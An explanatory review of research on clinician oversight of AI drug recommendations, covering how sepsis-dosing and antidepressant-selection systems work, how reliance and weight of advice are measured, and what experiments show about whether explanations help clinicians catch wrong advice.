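# Explanations and Clinician Oversight of AI Prescribing Recommendations

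## How AI recommends drugs and how trust in it is measured

An AI treatment recommendation is a drug, dose or change of treatment that software proposes for a particular patient. The software is a type of decision support system, which advises clinicians but leaves the decision to them. The simplest of these systems warn that two drugs interact. Others propose an insulin dose, a rate of intravenous fluid for a patient with sepsis, or one antibiotic out of a dozen candidates. Clinician oversight means that a doctor, nurse or pharmacist has both the authority and the practical ability to review, change or stop what the software proposes. Clinicians usually keep this authority and, supposedly, the practical ability to use it.

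Researchers know much more about AI that helps read scans than about AI that helps prescribe. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and 26 concerned treatment decisions. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participating clinicians, and only three concerned prescribing.

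### From a patient's record to a dose

The oldest method is a fixed rule. Experts write down a condition and a response, and the software checks the patient's record against the condition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes a typical case in which a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, and the software flags that the patient's potassium is low. Anyone can read such a rule and see why the warning appeared, but the rule can fail for patients the experts did not foresee.

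A second method replaces the written rule with a model trained on data from past patients. Jackson and colleagues use this difference to separate AI from older decision support, because a learned model is more complex and more opaque than programmed logic. One common technique is reinforcement learning, which searches for a good sequence of decisions. Developers divide each past hospital stay into time steps and record the patient's condition (blood pressure, laboratory results, age) and treatment at each step. They also record an eventual outcome, such as survival, and convert it into a numerical reward. The algorithm then searches for a policy, a mapping from conditions to treatments, with the highest expected reward. For a new patient, the system outputs the treatment that the policy assigns to the patient's current condition. Sepsis became a standard test for this approach because intensive-care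 units hold large records of how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) each patient received, according to Zhao (2026) in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*.

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes a less ambitious way to learn from records. The method recommends the treatments that clinicians most often chose for patients in the same condition, and can also take their outcomes into account. This keeps the advice close to existing practice, but presumably also repeats clinicians' habitual mistakes. Many medical models predict risk rather than recommend treatment. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, an October 2026 review, warns against treating the two as interchangeable, because a high predicted risk does not establish that any particular therapy would lower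 it.

Language models, the third method, learn from very large collections of text. A clinician or another program supplies the patient's notes and a question, and the model generates an answer in prose, often with reasons attached. The same model can therefore handle both antibiotics and antidepressants, whereas a trained dosing model does one job. However, according to Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, fluent answers may contain unsupported information and may vary with the wording of the prompt.

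### Why treatment advice is hard to grade

A biopsy can often settle a diagnosis, but treatment questions frequently have no equivalent test. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, give the example of a two-centimetre lung nodule found by accident in a hospital patient. The best way to manage the same nodule may differ between patients. Immediate biopsy may be best for someone unlikely to return, a scheduled outpatient biopsy for someone whose health system can arrange it, a scan for someone who dislikes invasive procedures, and repeated imaging for someone with a short life expectancy. Prescribing also continues over time. *Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* points to the monitoring and frequent adjustment that follow a treatment decision, as well as the patient's own part in it.

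Goh and colleagues ran a trial that scored physicians on five written cases. For each case, five experts agreed on a list of reasonable answers and how many points each was worth. Physicians with access to GPT-4, now an old model, averaged 43.0% of the available points, compared with 35.7% for physicians with conventional resources. The scoring did not deduct points for wrong answers, even if a physician copied a harmful suggestion from the model along with several good ones, so the scores cannot show whether the model misled anyone.

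The other difficulty is that each patient's outcome can be observed only under the treatment they received. If a doctor gives drug X and the patient recovers, nobody observes what drug Y would have done. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and large datasets do not remove it. Suppose doctors give the highest vasopressor doses to the patients nearest death, partly because of signs they see at the bedside but never record. High doses will then be associated with death in the records, and a model trained on those records may learn to recommend low doses because the patients who received high doses were sicker, not because of the drug's effect. Statisticians can estimate the missing outcomes, but the estimates depend on assumptions about what the records leave out. Zhao's main warning is that a policy's good score on historical data is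 not evidence that it will improve care.

*Personalizing Maintenance Rituximab in Follicular Lymphoma*, a 2026 study of a model that recommends for or against continued antibody treatment in a blood cancer, shows how hard it is to judge whether such recommendations are right. The model's developers grouped patients by whether their actual treatment matched the recommendation. They counted one group as support for the model even though these patients' cancer progressed after they received the drug as recommended. The developers interpreted the progression as a sign that these patients were high-risk and warranted treatment, but it would be equally expected if the drug had done nothing for them.

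Experiments on clinicians avoid this problem by fixing a standard beforehand. Researchers either treat a guideline or an expert panel's verdict as correct, or deliberately write some recommendations to be wrong. In most of the evidence on reliance, "right" and "wrong" advice means right or wrong by such a standard.

### Two kinds of explanation

Clinicians who cannot easily tell whether a recommendation is right may want to know how the model reached it. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. *Using Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in the Management of Blunt Splenic Trauma* applies one such model, a policy tree, to spleen injuries. The tree uses a short series of questions about the patient to select a treatment. However, the developers first had to estimate the outcomes of treatments that patients did not receive, and the finished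 tree does not show that step. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate step after the model has reached its output. It usually takes the form of feature importance, a list of which patient data moved the output and by how much, often computed with a method called Shapley values. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, and plausible if a clinician finds it medically sensible. Unlike an interpretable model's own calculation, a post-hoc explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Zhao makes the same point about post-hoc explanations in healthcare, while noting that they may help a clinician's review.

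### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a clinician's belief that a system's advice is good. Reliance is how far the clinician's decisions follow that advice. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe what people do to measure reliance. Either can be high while the other is low. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, while someone else may distrust a system but still have to rely on it.

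For patients, it matters that clinicians follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is called calibrated reliance. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking, is a common cause of over-reliance. The FDA guidance divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. A study that counts only accepted recommendations will miss errors of omission.

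A hypothetical system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Clinician A accepts 72 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. Clinician B accepts 76 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Clinician C accepts 60 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones.

| | Clinician A | Clinician B | Clinician C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall acceptance rate | 90% | 78% | 78% |
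| Share of right advice accepted | 90% (72 of 80) | 95% (76 of 80) | 75% (60 of 80) |
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 90% (18 of 20) | 10% (2 of 20) | 90% (18 of 20) |

The acceptance rates in the top row don't show how well each clinician tells right recommendations from wrong ones. A has the highest rate, but accepts nine recommendations in ten whether they are right or wrong. B and C have the same rate, but B distinguishes right from wrong recommendations very well, while C is more likely to accept a wrong one than a right one. If we assume that rejecting wrong advice always leads to a right prescription and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one, A finishes with 74 right prescriptions, B with 94 and C with 62. A clinician who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have had 80, so A's reviewing made the results slightly worse.

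Even the two lower rows can overstate how well a doctor uses the advice. If B would have prescribed the same drug anyway in 70 of the 80 cases where the advice was right, accepting it in those cases doesn't show that it changed B's decision. Only the other 10 cases test whether B follows good advice that contradicts an initial view, and B did so in 6 of them, or 60%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures reliance this way, using only cases where the person's first decision differs from the AI's advice and calculating acceptance separately for right and wrong advice. This method requires a record of the first decision. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected one, mostly from lay participants, but in a clinic the recommendation may well be on the screen before the doctor has made a decision.

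Few medical studies measure whether trust is calibrated. Among the 57 studies in the review by Strong and colleagues that measured trust, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour and 6 measured calibration (some used more than one method). Findings that clinicians trust an AI system are therefore usually based on clinicians' own reports.

### Weight of advice

Doses come in amounts, so a clinician can go part of the way towards a recommendation. Psychologists had already met this problem in experiments on human advice, in which a "judge" makes an estimate, hears from an "adviser" and then revises. Their measure is the weight of advice:

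weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a doctor first decides on 100 ml of fluid per hour, the system advises 200, and the doctor then prescribes 150. The weight of advice is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the doctor kept the original dose, and 1 means the doctor adopted the system's.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people, on tasks such as estimating the distance between cities. People moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. How good the adviser seemed was the only factor that independently predicted how much weight people gave the advice overall. Hospitals therefore have reason for some caution in how they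 introduce prescribing software, since a flattering description could lead clinicians to give more weight to all of its advice, including its errors.

The formula does not include the correct dose. A doctor who prescribed 150 ml/h scores 0.5 whether the right dose was 200, meaning the doctor relied on the advice too little, or 100, meaning too much. A group average of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because every doctor may have moved halfway toward the advice, or half may have adopted it fully while the rest ignored it.

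The formula also has smaller gaps. It divides by zero when the advice equals the first decision, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treats such cases as missing. The same study follows the common practice of moving values below 0 up to 0 and values above 1 down to 1. A doctor who reacted to the advice of 200 by cutting the dose from 100 to 80 would score −0.2, which becomes 0, the same score as a doctor who never looked at the advice. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* raises the possibility that people use advice in some way even when its measured weight is zero. For example, a doctor might recheck the chart because of the advice and then keep the original dose with better reason.

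### The two claims

The case for letting AI recommend drugs rests partly on the claim that explanations calibrate reliance, meaning that they help clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice. There is a reasonable psychological argument for this. People generally give advice too little weight, and *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes one proposed cause, which is that they know the reasons for their own judgement but not the adviser's. An explanation supplies the missing reasons. But it improves calibration only if the reasons look worse when the advice is wrong. If explanations are equally persuasive either way, a clinician who accepted 72 right and 18 wrong recommendations without them could accept 76 right and 19 wrong with them. The clinician's trust might well rise too, but they would be no better at telling good advice from bad.

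Evidence from medicine, mostly from diagnosis, is mixed on whether explanations help clinicians. Jackson and colleagues could compare clinicians' performance with and without explanations in 13 studies. Performance improved with explanations in five, did not change in six and worsened in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

The other claim is that a clinician in charge catches the AI's errors. US law relies on a similar assumption. Under the FDA guidance, decision support software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it lets the clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation instead of relying primarily on it. The agency considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Even with enough time,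 the clinician must notice that something is wrong, know a better option and be willing to overrule the system. Clinicians A and B have the same authority over the prescription, but A stops 2 of the 20 errors and B stops 18.

Testing this claim requires a study that includes some wrong advice and measures how much of it reaches the patient, or would have. Strong and colleagues found a gap between what policy expects of human oversight and what researchers evaluate. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues collected, 13 analysed right and wrong advice separately, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

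## Choosing antidepressants with deliberately wrong advice

Doctors mostly choose antidepressants by trial and error, and only about 42% to 53% of patients respond, according to *Machine Learning for Comparative Antidepressant Selection in Major Depressive Disorder*. Several drugs are usually defensible for the same patient, so a poor recommendation may not look absurd. GPT-4 listed poor or contraindicated antidepressants alongside suitable ones in many of the evaluations covered by the systematic review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*.

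*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment with 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists. It was an early test of how prescribers respond to deliberately wrong antidepressant advice and to the explanations that come with it.

### The experiment

Each clinician worked through 17 scenarios in random order. Each scenario described a fictional patient with depression who had already tried one drug that failed and had a medical condition that made some other drugs a bad idea. In five scenarios the clinician chose an antidepressant without help. In the other 12, the screen also showed five recommended drugs, highlighted one as the best, and gave the predicted chance that the patient would stay on each drug for at least three months.

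The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a model. Each clinician saw eight scenarios in which the top recommendation was right and four in which it was wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with hypertensive heart disease, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs. The researchers changed only the top drug in the wrong-advice scenarios, so the rest of the list was still reasonable.

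The recommendations came with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation at all
- a placebo, which stated only that "recommendations are based on patients' ICD-9 codes" (standard codes for diagnoses)
- a feature-based explanation, which highlighted four items in the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction
- a heuristic-based explanation, which gave prescribing rules of thumb that applied to the patient, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia

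No model produced the advice, so the feature-based explanation could not be faithful to a model's computation. The experiment tested only the effect of an explanation that looks plausible.

To set the reference answer, five psychopharmacologists (specialists in psychiatric drugs) rated 24 antidepressants for each patient. They gave 0 for a worst choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 1 for a best one. The most common of the five ratings became the drug's value, and clinicians received the value of the drug they picked as their score. An average of 0.357 is therefore a mean rating, not the share of choices that were right, and it is lower than the 0.5 a clinician would have scored by picking a fair drug every time.

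### What the advice did to the scores

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice and 0.356 with it. The simulated system would have scored 0.667 alone, because its top drug was worth 1 in two thirds of the scenarios and 0 in the rest. A clinician who accepted every top recommendation would therefore have scored nearly twice the participants' average.

The overall average hides two opposite effects. From a baseline of 0.357, clinicians' scores rose to 0.384 when the advice was right and fell to 0.299 when it was wrong. The fall was small but statistically significant, while the rise was not significant. With two right recommendations for each wrong one, the gain of 0.027 per scenario from right advice and the loss of 0.058 from wrong advice almost exactly cancel. Taken at face value, these figures imply that advice must be right about 68% of the time to leave clinicians no worse off. This threshold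 is very rough, since the true gain from right advice could plausibly be zero or twice the estimate.

Under-reliance looks like the larger problem in Jacobs and colleagues' data, although they emphasise over-reliance. Clinicians who were shown a best-rated drug at the top of the screen averaged only 0.384 out of 1.

Clinicians' confidence in their decisions hardly changed, averaging 3.67 out of 5 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. They rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52), but wrong advice still made their choices worse.

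### What the explanations did

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 (0.250–0.345) |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 (0.262–0.359) |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 (0.214–0.310) |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 (0.277–0.376) |

When the advice was right, the type of explanation made no significant difference. When it was wrong, only the feature-based condition had a score significantly below the unaided 0.357. Feature-based explanations may have made the wrong advice more persuasive, but this result does not establish that. Jacobs and colleagues lean toward this interpretation when they write that explanations "can exacerbate issues of overreliance".

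The experiment doesn't establish that wrong advice has a different effect with a feature-based explanation than with no explanation, because the difference between the two conditions (0.262 and 0.298, respectively) was not significant. One condition can differ significantly from a baseline while another does not, even if the two don't differ significantly from each other. Each clinician also saw each type of explanation with wrong advice only once, which limited the experiment's power to detect differences between them.

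The results do support the narrower conclusion that wrong advice lowered scores, and there is no good evidence that any of the explanations prevented it. Heuristics came closest to preventing it, at 0.327, but this could easily be noise. This still counts against the idea that explanations calibrate reliance. If we weight each row of the table two to one, as in the experiment, all four conditions score between 0.34 and 0.37, about the same as clinicians with no advice.

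### Why include a placebo

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) traces the placebo explanation to a psychology experiment in which a researcher asked to go ahead of other people at a library copying machine. When the request was small, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which adds no information.

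Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock diet app. The app recommended a salad for a woman, and participants knew she disliked salad. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad. Four of ten chose it when the app gave an empty explanation, and the same number did when it gave a real one. The groups are tiny, but the results illustrate the problem. If an explanation makes people accept more advice, the cause may be its content or just the presence of something that looks like a reason. Researchers can distinguish the two only by comparing the explanation with a placebo.

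The placebo had no visible effect of this kind among the clinicians, who scored 0.357 with right advice, the same as without any advice. But the experiment did not show that real content mattered either, since feature-based explanations did not differ significantly from the placebo. Clinicians rated the helpfulness of right advice at 3.53 out of 5 with the placebo and 3.54 with either of the real explanations, so a developer could not have used these ratings to tell which explanations contained any information.

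### Familiarity with machine learning

Clinicians who described themselves as "not at all familiar" with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who were "extremely familiar". Scores fell as familiarity rose, which suggests that the more familiar clinicians were not rejecting the advice out of informed scepticism. They were also more confident, and they rated the advice as more useful even though they followed it less. The top recommendation was right two thirds of the time, so rejecting it almost every time was poor calibration.

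The 5% figure is suspiciously low, since someone picking at random among the 24 rated drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. In 2019, Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants over two days through social media and word of mouth, and gave each a $20 gift card. Of the 220 participants, 96 called themselves very or extremely familiar with machine learning. When Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) asked psychiatrists in Canada a similar question for *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, only 6 of 74 chose the top two points of the scale. Some participants in the earlier experiment may have exaggerated or clicked through carelessly, which would produce the same pattern.

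Later results on familiarity with AI are mixed. In the Canadian experiment, psychiatrists who knew more about AI rated its summaries of patient notes lower, but their knowledge had no clear link to how they rated its treatment recommendations. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, surveyed 420 US physicians about fictional cases and found the opposite of what Jacobs and colleagues did. Physicians with earlier exposure to AI agreed more strongly that its output had contributed to their decision. Although this finding is self-reported and the 34% and 5% come from actual choices, it is a reason not to base training policy on the older finding.

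### McCradden's response and the weak points of the design

The reference answer is the most obvious thing to criticize. The five experts all came from the northeastern United States, and no real patient took any of the drugs. In *When is accuracy off-target?*, a letter to the journal that published the experiment, the bioethicist McCradden (2021) questions whether "accuracy" is the right measure. The choice of an antidepressant also depends on which side effects a patient will tolerate and what they can afford. McCradden asks whether a clinician who prescribes a more affordable drug has chosen incorrectly.

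This objection applies most strongly to the low unaided score. If clinicians with a typical ten years of prescribing experience score lower than they would by making a "fair" choice every time, the experts' standard may well have been too narrow, or the answers careless. The objection is weaker for the harm from wrong advice, because the same standard applied with and without advice, and the wrong recommendations were drugs the experts had rated as the worst choices for those patients.

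McCradden also suggests that feature-based explanations might be especially persuasive because they resemble the way clinicians fit medical evidence to a particular patient. Jacobs and colleagues offer a different reason, that these explanations contained less information and were easier to take in. Both reasons are sensible, but the experiment did not establish that feature-based explanations were more persuasive.

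McCradden proposes that clinicians familiar with machine learning found the predicted risk of dropping out useful as one consideration among several, without basing their decision on it alone. This fits their high usefulness ratings but doesn't explain their lower scores. McCradden cannot easily dismiss those scores, because she relied on the same measure as evidence of over-trust.

The study also used only five patient cases. The researchers changed names and ages between scenarios, but each clinician saw each case three or four times on average. A clinician who recognised a case might repeat an earlier answer, which would make advice look less influential than it is. Because the order was random, a clinician could see a drug recommended for a patient and later see the same patient in an "unaided" scenario. With so few cases, the size of the harm may also depend heavily on which wrong drugs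 the researchers chose.

The researchers labelled every recommendation as coming from a different model so that clinicians would not form a general view of the system's accuracy. This choice most limits how well the results apply to practice. Clinicians could not learn that the advice was right two thirds of the time, so their reluctance to follow it was fairly reasonable. In a clinic, a psychiatrist might use one system for months and learn where it fails, or grow complacent after a long run of good advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, follows changes in trust over 21 consecutive cases with right and wrong advice, which is closer to that situation.

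### Later studies of drug choice

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication. The closest follow-up is the experiment by Maslej and colleagues, in which 83 psychiatrists and trainees reviewed four visits by one fictional patient. Half of the treatment recommendations contradicted guidelines, such as one to lower the patient's dose when she was improving on it. Participants rated right recommendations at 3.37 out of 5 and wrong ones at 1.80. Jacobs and colleagues found a much smaller gap in helpfulness ratings, 3.52 versus 3.40. Perhaps the errors were easier to spot in the Maslej experiment. But its participants did not have to prescribe anything, and the Jacobs experiment gives reason to doubt that ratings predict prescriptions.

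Maslej and colleagues also told half of the participants that the advice came from an AI and half that it came from the patient's psychiatrist. The AI label lowered ratings of correct recommendations from 3.61 to 3.13 but did not significantly change ratings of incorrect ones. If participants prescribed according to these ratings, the label would add to under-reliance on correct advice without reducing errors from incorrect advice.

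Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency*, recorded prescriptions before and after 22 physicians saw simulated predictions of remission and side effects. Physicians changed the drug they prescribed in 33.3% of cases when they could set the importance of each outcome themselves, 26.3% when they saw only the probabilities, and 15.8% when experts had set the importance of each outcome. These seem to be six, five and three changed prescriptions. The pilot included no deliberately wrong advice, so it cannot show whether the changes were improvements.

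Trials with real patients have the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that combined a guideline algorithm with predicted chances of remission for ten treatments. Depression remitted in 12 of 42 patients whose clinicians had the system and in none of 19 controls. The trial stopped early for lack of money, several of its authors worked for or held shares in the developer, and a third of clinicians did not open the AI's predictions at the first visit. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the predictions from that of the guideline algorithm.

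The PETRUSHKA trial, with 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK, comes closer to what McCradden wanted, because its software takes the patient's preferences about side effects into account. Psychiatric News' *Patients Are More Likely to Continue Antidepressants Chosen by a Decision-Support Tool* (2026) reports that after eight weeks 17% of patients in the software group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% under usual care. Assessors who did not know each patient's group found no significant difference in symptoms. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) adds that the benefit appeared in primary care (16% stopped, against 28%) and was not significant among patients treated by psychiatrists. Almost nine in ten of the clinicians in the 2021 experiment were psychiatrists, so general practitioners might gain more from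 right advice, and lose more from wrong advice, than those clinicians did.

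## Sepsis dosing on screen and in a simulated ward

Intensive care doctors treating sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, may change a dose every hour, whereas psychiatrists usually wait weeks to learn whether an antidepressant works. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, doctors treating sepsis have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial blood pressure above 65 mmHg. They give intravenous fluid until it stops helping, usually at least 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, and add a vasopressor if the patient is still in shock. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two treatments. This leaves room for AI to help, but it also means there is no agreed correct dose to check an AI's recommendation against.

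### How the AI Clinician learns a dose

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known system for this problem. The AI Clinician proposes a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor, which it learned by reinforcement learning from the records of 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. Its developers, most of them at Imperial College London, cut each stay into four-hour blocks and defined four things:

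- The state is the patient's condition during one block. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups, using 48 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The model treats all patients in a group as alike.
- The action is the treatment during the block. There are five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, so there are 25 possible actions.
- The reward comes at the end of the record, on a scale from −100 to 100. Survival earns a reward and death a penalty.
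- The value of an action, usually written Q, is the final reward the model expects if the patient gets this treatment now and the policy's treatments afterwards.

The algorithm calculates Q from what happened next to past patients:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here s is the current state and a is the treatment. P(s′ | s, a) is the share of past patients who moved to state s′ after receiving that treatment in state s, and V(s′) is the expected final reward from that next state onwards. (Such models usually also shrink later rewards slightly, which this formula leaves out.)

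Suppose that of the past patients in some state who got extra vasopressor, 70% moved to a state worth 80 and 30% to one worth −20. The value of extra vasopressor is then 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−20) = 50. If patients who got extra fluid instead split evenly between the same two states, the value of extra fluid is 30, so the model recommends the vasopressor. The calculation doesn't use any information about how a vasopressor affects blood vessels.

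V depends on the treatments that come later, so the algorithm works in rounds. It calculates all the values under one policy, switches every state to its highest-valued treatment, and repeats until no switch helps. The resulting policy used less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. In a second set of US records, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time but would have received them 30% of the time under the AI Clinician's policy.

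### Why its advice is hard to validate

That second set covered 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value there at 84.5, against 56.9 for the treatments doctors had given. In its announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London claimed more boldly that the system matched or was better than the doctors' decision 98% of the time. Nobody had treated a patient on the AI Clinician's advice, so it could be judged better only by an estimate from old records.

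The estimate of 84.5 comes from weighted importance sampling. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that this method averages the outcomes of past patients, giving more weight to those whose doctors acted as the policy would have. Close matches become scarce over a long stay. If doctors had an 80% chance of matching the policy in each four-hour block, independent of the other blocks, only about 2% of patients would match it in all 18 blocks of a three-day stay, so the estimate may depend heavily on a few unusual patients. Zhao adds that a policy may recommend rare treatments where the records have the least evidence about them. In the copy of the AI Clinician that Sivaraman and colleagues built, a treatment needed only six recorded uses in a state to receive a value.

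The developers' other evidence was that death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. But the sickest patients tend to get unusually high doses, so the same pattern would appear even if the AI Clinician's advice had no merit beyond resembling normal care.

Later systems have mostly stayed at the same stage. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists several newer sepsis-dosing models, all evaluated only retrospectively.

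Imperial College London planned two studies in working intensive care units. *AI Clinician XP1*, which got a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022, describes a test at two National Health Service trusts in "shadow mode", meaning that the doctors on duty don't see the recommendations. *AI Clinician XP2* describes the next step, in which the system would run in real time at the bedside in four London units. XP2 would include only 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients, to prepare for a large randomised trial. Imperial expected to finish XP2 in June 2023 but last updated the registry entry that February, and it does not appear to have published any results. Eight years after the AI Clinician's introduction, there seems to be no published evidence on whether patients do better when doctors follow its recommendations.

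### Eighty-six doctors at a screen

Researchers can still measure whether the advice changes what doctors prescribe, even if they can't tell whether the change is good. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured this in 86 intensive care doctors with a median of 11 years' clinical experience. The research team included several of the AI Clinician's developers.

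Each doctor worked through 16 patients on a computer and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. The first four patients were practice. For the other 12, the screen showed the patient's data alone, with the range of doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same state, with the AI Clinician's dose, or with that dose and an explanation. Every doctor went through these four arms of the experiment, with different patients in each. Because different doctors saw the same patient in different arms, the researchers could compare doses for one patient with and without advice.

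| Shown with the patient's data | Fluid: difference from unaided doctors | Vasopressor: difference from unaided doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h (p = 0.87) | 0.04 µg/kg/min (p = 0.20) |
| AI dose | 90 ml/h (p = 0.002) | 0.05 µg/kg/min (p = 0.010) |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 ml/h (p = 0.007) | 0.05 µg/kg/min (p = 0.002) |

The AI's dose clearly influenced prescriptions, but adding an explanation made no visible difference. The researchers counted a dose 50 ml above the unaided average the same as one 50 ml below it. Two groups of unaided doctors would therefore also have shown a gap, so some of the 90 ml/h is presumably noise. The result also doesn't establish that AI influences doctors more than colleagues do, because the tests compared each kind of information with no information, and the colleagues' doses differed from the AI's.

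The explanation listed the five variables on which the patient came closest to the average of their group, one of 750 into which the AI Clinician sorts patients. It showed doctors why the software had put the patient in that group, but not why the policy recommended a particular dose for the group. Several doctors said the variables did not seem physiologically plausible. So the experiment gives good evidence that this sort of list adds little, but much weaker evidence about explanations of the dose itself.

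Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and the ratings did not predict how closely a doctor's doses followed the explained advice. Helpfulness ratings were also a poor guide to what clinicians did in the antidepressant experiment. The doctors' attitudes to AI and years of experience were at most very weakly related to how closely they followed its advice.

At the end, the doctors rated how important different kinds of evidence would be for their use of such a system. Randomised trials scored 3.33 out of 5 and observational studies 3.01. A preference for trials is expected, but this one is surprisingly small given how little the observational evidence establishes here. The advice had already shifted the doctors' doses, although no trial supported it.

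### Taking part of the advice

An average shift in dose can't show what individual doctors do with a recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians at a US academic hospital system to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four real patients from past records. The researchers chose moments when their copy of the AI Clinician disagreed with what most doctors had done. For both fluids and vasopressors, clinicians could start or increase treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

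The first patient came with no AI advice, and the second came with a text recommendation. The third patient's recommendation included a chart of the five variables that had most influenced the patient's state. The fourth patient's had a different chart, which ranked five possible treatments by estimated value and showed how often past doctors had chosen each one.

Clinicians chose what the AI recommended about 42% of the time when they could see its recommendation, compared with 33% when they couldn't. The two charts did not change this rate. With the variable chart, however, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points higher for usefulness on a seven-point scale, and 1.08 points higher for its effect on their confidence. Everyone saw the four displays in the same order, so growing familiarity may account for some of the increase. Even so, this is another experiment in which an explanation improved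 clinicians' opinions of the AI without changing their decisions.

More surprisingly, only 50% of decisions made with AI matched the choice of most of the senior doctors in the study, compared with 63% of those made without it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that differed from the senior doctors' choice, only six matched the AI's recommendation completely. The advice seems to have moved some clinicians away from the usual treatment but not all the way to the recommended one, although the numbers are too small to be sure.

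The recordings suggest how this happened. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups:

- Seven ignored the AI. They settled on a plan from their own assessment, and in three decisions never mentioned the recommendation at all.
- Twelve "negotiated", taking up some parts of a recommendation and rejecting or postponing others.
- Three either accepted a recommendation whole or overruled it, mainly depending on how certain they already felt.
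- Two accepted at least part of the advice every time.

Negotiating clinicians accepted the advice on one treatment but not the other in 14 of their 36 decisions. One planned to start with fluid and add the recommended vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A study that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would count this as a rejection. Weight of advice, which measures how far a dose moves, would reflect a compromise on the amount but not the delayed vasopressor, because the initial vasopressor dose is zero.

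Clinicians raised some objections that an explanation could not address. The AI recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours for one patient, which a clinician compared to sprinkling water on her. The dose was low partly because of how the developers had divided fluid doses into five levels. Most four-hour blocks in the records involved little fluid, so the levels were low. Eleven clinicians also said they would want more information from the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, or by using ultrasound. The model had no access to such tests.

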